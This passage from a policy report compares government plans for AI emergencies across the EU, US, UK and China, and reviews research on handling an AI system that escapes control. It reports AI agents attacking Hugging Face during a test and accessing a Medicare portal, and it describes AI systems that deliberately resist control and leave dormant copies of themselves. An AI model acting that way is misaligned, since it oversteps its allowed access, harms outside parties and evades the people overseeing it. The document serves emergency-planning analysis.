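The EU has the most detailed reporting deadlines. Companies can follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have longer deadlines. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code, which removes one reason to delay.

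Article 73 of the AI Act also sets a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Mengesha and colleagues date it from 2 August 2026. But an amending law that took effect in July postponed the main obligations for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until then. The separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models matter more in an emergency.

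A reporting deadline triggers action by the company but does not specify what the government should do next. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the European, Californian and New York rules all depend on whoever receives the report being able to find the source of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, though none of the rules provides for this. The European Commission can legally make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the procedure suits a regulatory dispute better than the first hours of an emergency. The Commission's AI Office also cannot command police, cybersecurity teams or health services, which remain under national governments.

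Britain has the opposite combination, with a well-developed system for general emergencies and no law on the most capable AI models. Its National Risk Register classifies AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. This affects who prepares, because acute risks on the register have lead departments, and the most serious have plans for when the Cabinet Office should take over. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities the country needs to deal with AI emergencies.

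The nearest substitute is the National Capabilities Assessment, in which the Cabinet Office checks whether the government could respond to many kinds of emergency. The 2026 edition covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. For the first time, it also included red-teaming, in which reviewers look for weaknesses in the findings. That is an improvement on 2020, when the centre of government relied on the health department's own assurances. But a general assessment can miss a capability that only AI emergencies require, such as finding every copy of a stolen model.

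British ministers would have general powers and money in an AI emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary emergency regulations, though they did not use it in 2020 and nobody has tested it on an AI company. The Treasury's Contingencies Fund can pay for urgent needs before Parliament votes on the spending, and Parliament raised the fund's limit within days in March 2020.

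The table summarises the answers. "Not public" means that a government may have an arrangement but has not published it.

| Plan or duty | Lead with power over others | Trigger | Legal authority | Money at once | Exercise with tracked findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: general plan and AI guidelines | Yes, once a national command exists; before that, depends on the type of incident | Severity levels for AI services; conditions for a national response to AI not public | Broad, if the incident fits one of four categories | General budgets; any sum for AI not public | Exercises required; AI findings not public |
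| US: AI Action Plan | No | None | No new powers | None attached | Not public |
| US: AI cybersecurity playbook | CISA coordinates but cannot direct companies | A voluntary report | Existing cybersecurity law | A small fund for cyber incidents | Two tabletop exercises; tracking not public |
| EU: reporting duties | AI Office receives reports but does not direct national responders | Yes for companies, none for governments | Yes, over general-purpose models | None in the AI rules | Not public |
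| UK: risk register and capabilities assessment | Nobody named for AI | Not public | General emergency powers, untested on AI | Yes, through a general fund | Assessment red-teamed; AI exercise findings not public |

Every row in the table is missing at least one answer. Secrecy explains some of the gaps, because governments have good reason to hide how they would track a hostile AI system, but they have much less reason to hide who is in charge.

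### Proposals for a model that escapes control

Researchers have begun to draft the parts of AI emergency plans that governments have left out. Two RAND studies from 2025 address loss of control of AI. Somani and colleagues propose a preparedness framework that stresses readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that governments should start planning their response now, and offer a first outline. Both studies focus on institutions, and the pandemic record supports that focus.

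In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes in more detail what responders would do. He considers only catastrophic cases and divides those that people could still bring under control into two types. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately resists human control. In an accidental one, nobody intends the harm, as when many automated systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene.

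He wants a different response to each type. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic interruptions prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. Adversarial incidents call for measures that leaders authorise one after another and maintain until they have verified that the threat is gone. There are three levels of severity:

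- At the lowest level, responders isolate particular systems, increase monitoring or use automatic kill switches.
- At the middle level, they shut down parts of national networks and deny the AI system computing power.
- At the highest, they shut down power or industrial production, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher calls the step after containment threat neutralisation. An AI system may have left dormant copies on other devices, so switching the network back on too early could restart the incident. Governments that lifted restrictions in 2020 while the virus was still circulating had the same problem.

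The framework's main weakness is that Gruetzemacher sets aside detection and verification, arguing that the response should work even if both are poor. But his scheme depends on telling an accident from an attack, and officials can't do that until they verify what is happening. A circuit-breaker that resets automatically could help a hostile system, and an escalating campaign against a malfunction could do more harm than the malfunction itself. The pandemic exercises Crimson Contagion and Cygnus skipped the hardest early decisions in the same way.

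His argument about resilience is stronger. He points out that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that food, medicine and electricity supplies can withstand it. In March 2020, British ministers did not know whether supplies could withstand a lockdown. Backup supplies would also be useful in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money would not be wasted even if no AI system ever escaped.

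### Two incidents as partial tests

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involved OpenAI, and they show how slowly information can travel even when the harm is limited. The first is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's account and press reports from August give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew or learned what |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
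| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face could see the intrusion and OpenAI had the records that explained it, but for a week after the attack ended neither company fully understood what had happened. A government that waited for OpenAI to report would have learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it.

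The reporting rules would also have been hard to apply to this incident. SB 53 would not have covered it as a loss of control, because nobody reported a death or injury. The EU Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits better. If the Code applies to a model under test and the breach was serious enough, a report would have been due by 25 July, counting from 20 July.

The second incident was the access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported it to the government 84 days later, on 10 September. About as much time passed between the first international notice of COVID-19 and the British lockdown. The delay alone does not show who was at fault, so an investigation would first need to establish when OpenAI discovered the access. If it did so only in September, its monitoring failed, and a shorter legal deadline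 would have made no difference. If it knew in June or July, its reporting failed, and a deadline with penalties might have helped.

It is unclear whether any government worked from a written plan in either case, so both are better tests of detection and reporting than of government response. Both were also mild compared with the emergencies planners worry about, and companies might report faster if lives were at stake. But the early signs of COVID-19 in January 2020 were mild too, and a government that hears about small incidents months late will have little practice when a large one begins.

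### The measures of autumn 2026

The American government responded to the summer's incidents and warnings with three measures. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The voluntary accord commits them to finding and correcting safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin note that it does not require them to report to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. It would not have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare portal sooner.

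The second measure is more relevant to emergencies. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Lee and Hedlin, it is developing ways for companies to report breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents to the government. The force could become the federal recipient that such reports have lacked, and its head is senior enough to reach the president. But it is not a regulator, so other bodies would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. HHS was in a similar position after Crimson Contagion. Clayton also has another demanding job, as the heads of the White House pandemic office sometimes did.

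The third measure is a channel through which the United States and China would warn each other about serious AI incidents. It grew out of Trump's visit to China in May, when the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, ending a two-year gap in direct talks on AI safety (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). They agreed on the channel in September (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

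The channel was still unfinished on 10 November. In a speech that day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were creating it, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

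A direct line could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack by the other. Its usefulness depends on what each government knows, and Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in neither country currently provide the information the channel would need. The AI channel also has no public reporting criteria like those in the International Health Regulations.

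Each government also has to decide who will answer the call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither China nor the United States has a settled structure for governing the most advanced AI as a matter of national security. Lee and Hedlin report that at least four bodies share oversight in China and that it has no specialised central agency for AI safety. China's government has more power over its companies than the US government does, but an urgent message could still reach an official who lacks the technical knowledge to judge it or the authority to act on it.

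The two presidents met again in November at the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. At the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so a binding agreement seems unlikely soon. The understanding may still restrain the two leaders, but their officials have no text to train on. States in Crimson Contagion had similar trouble with an oral promise about federal grants.
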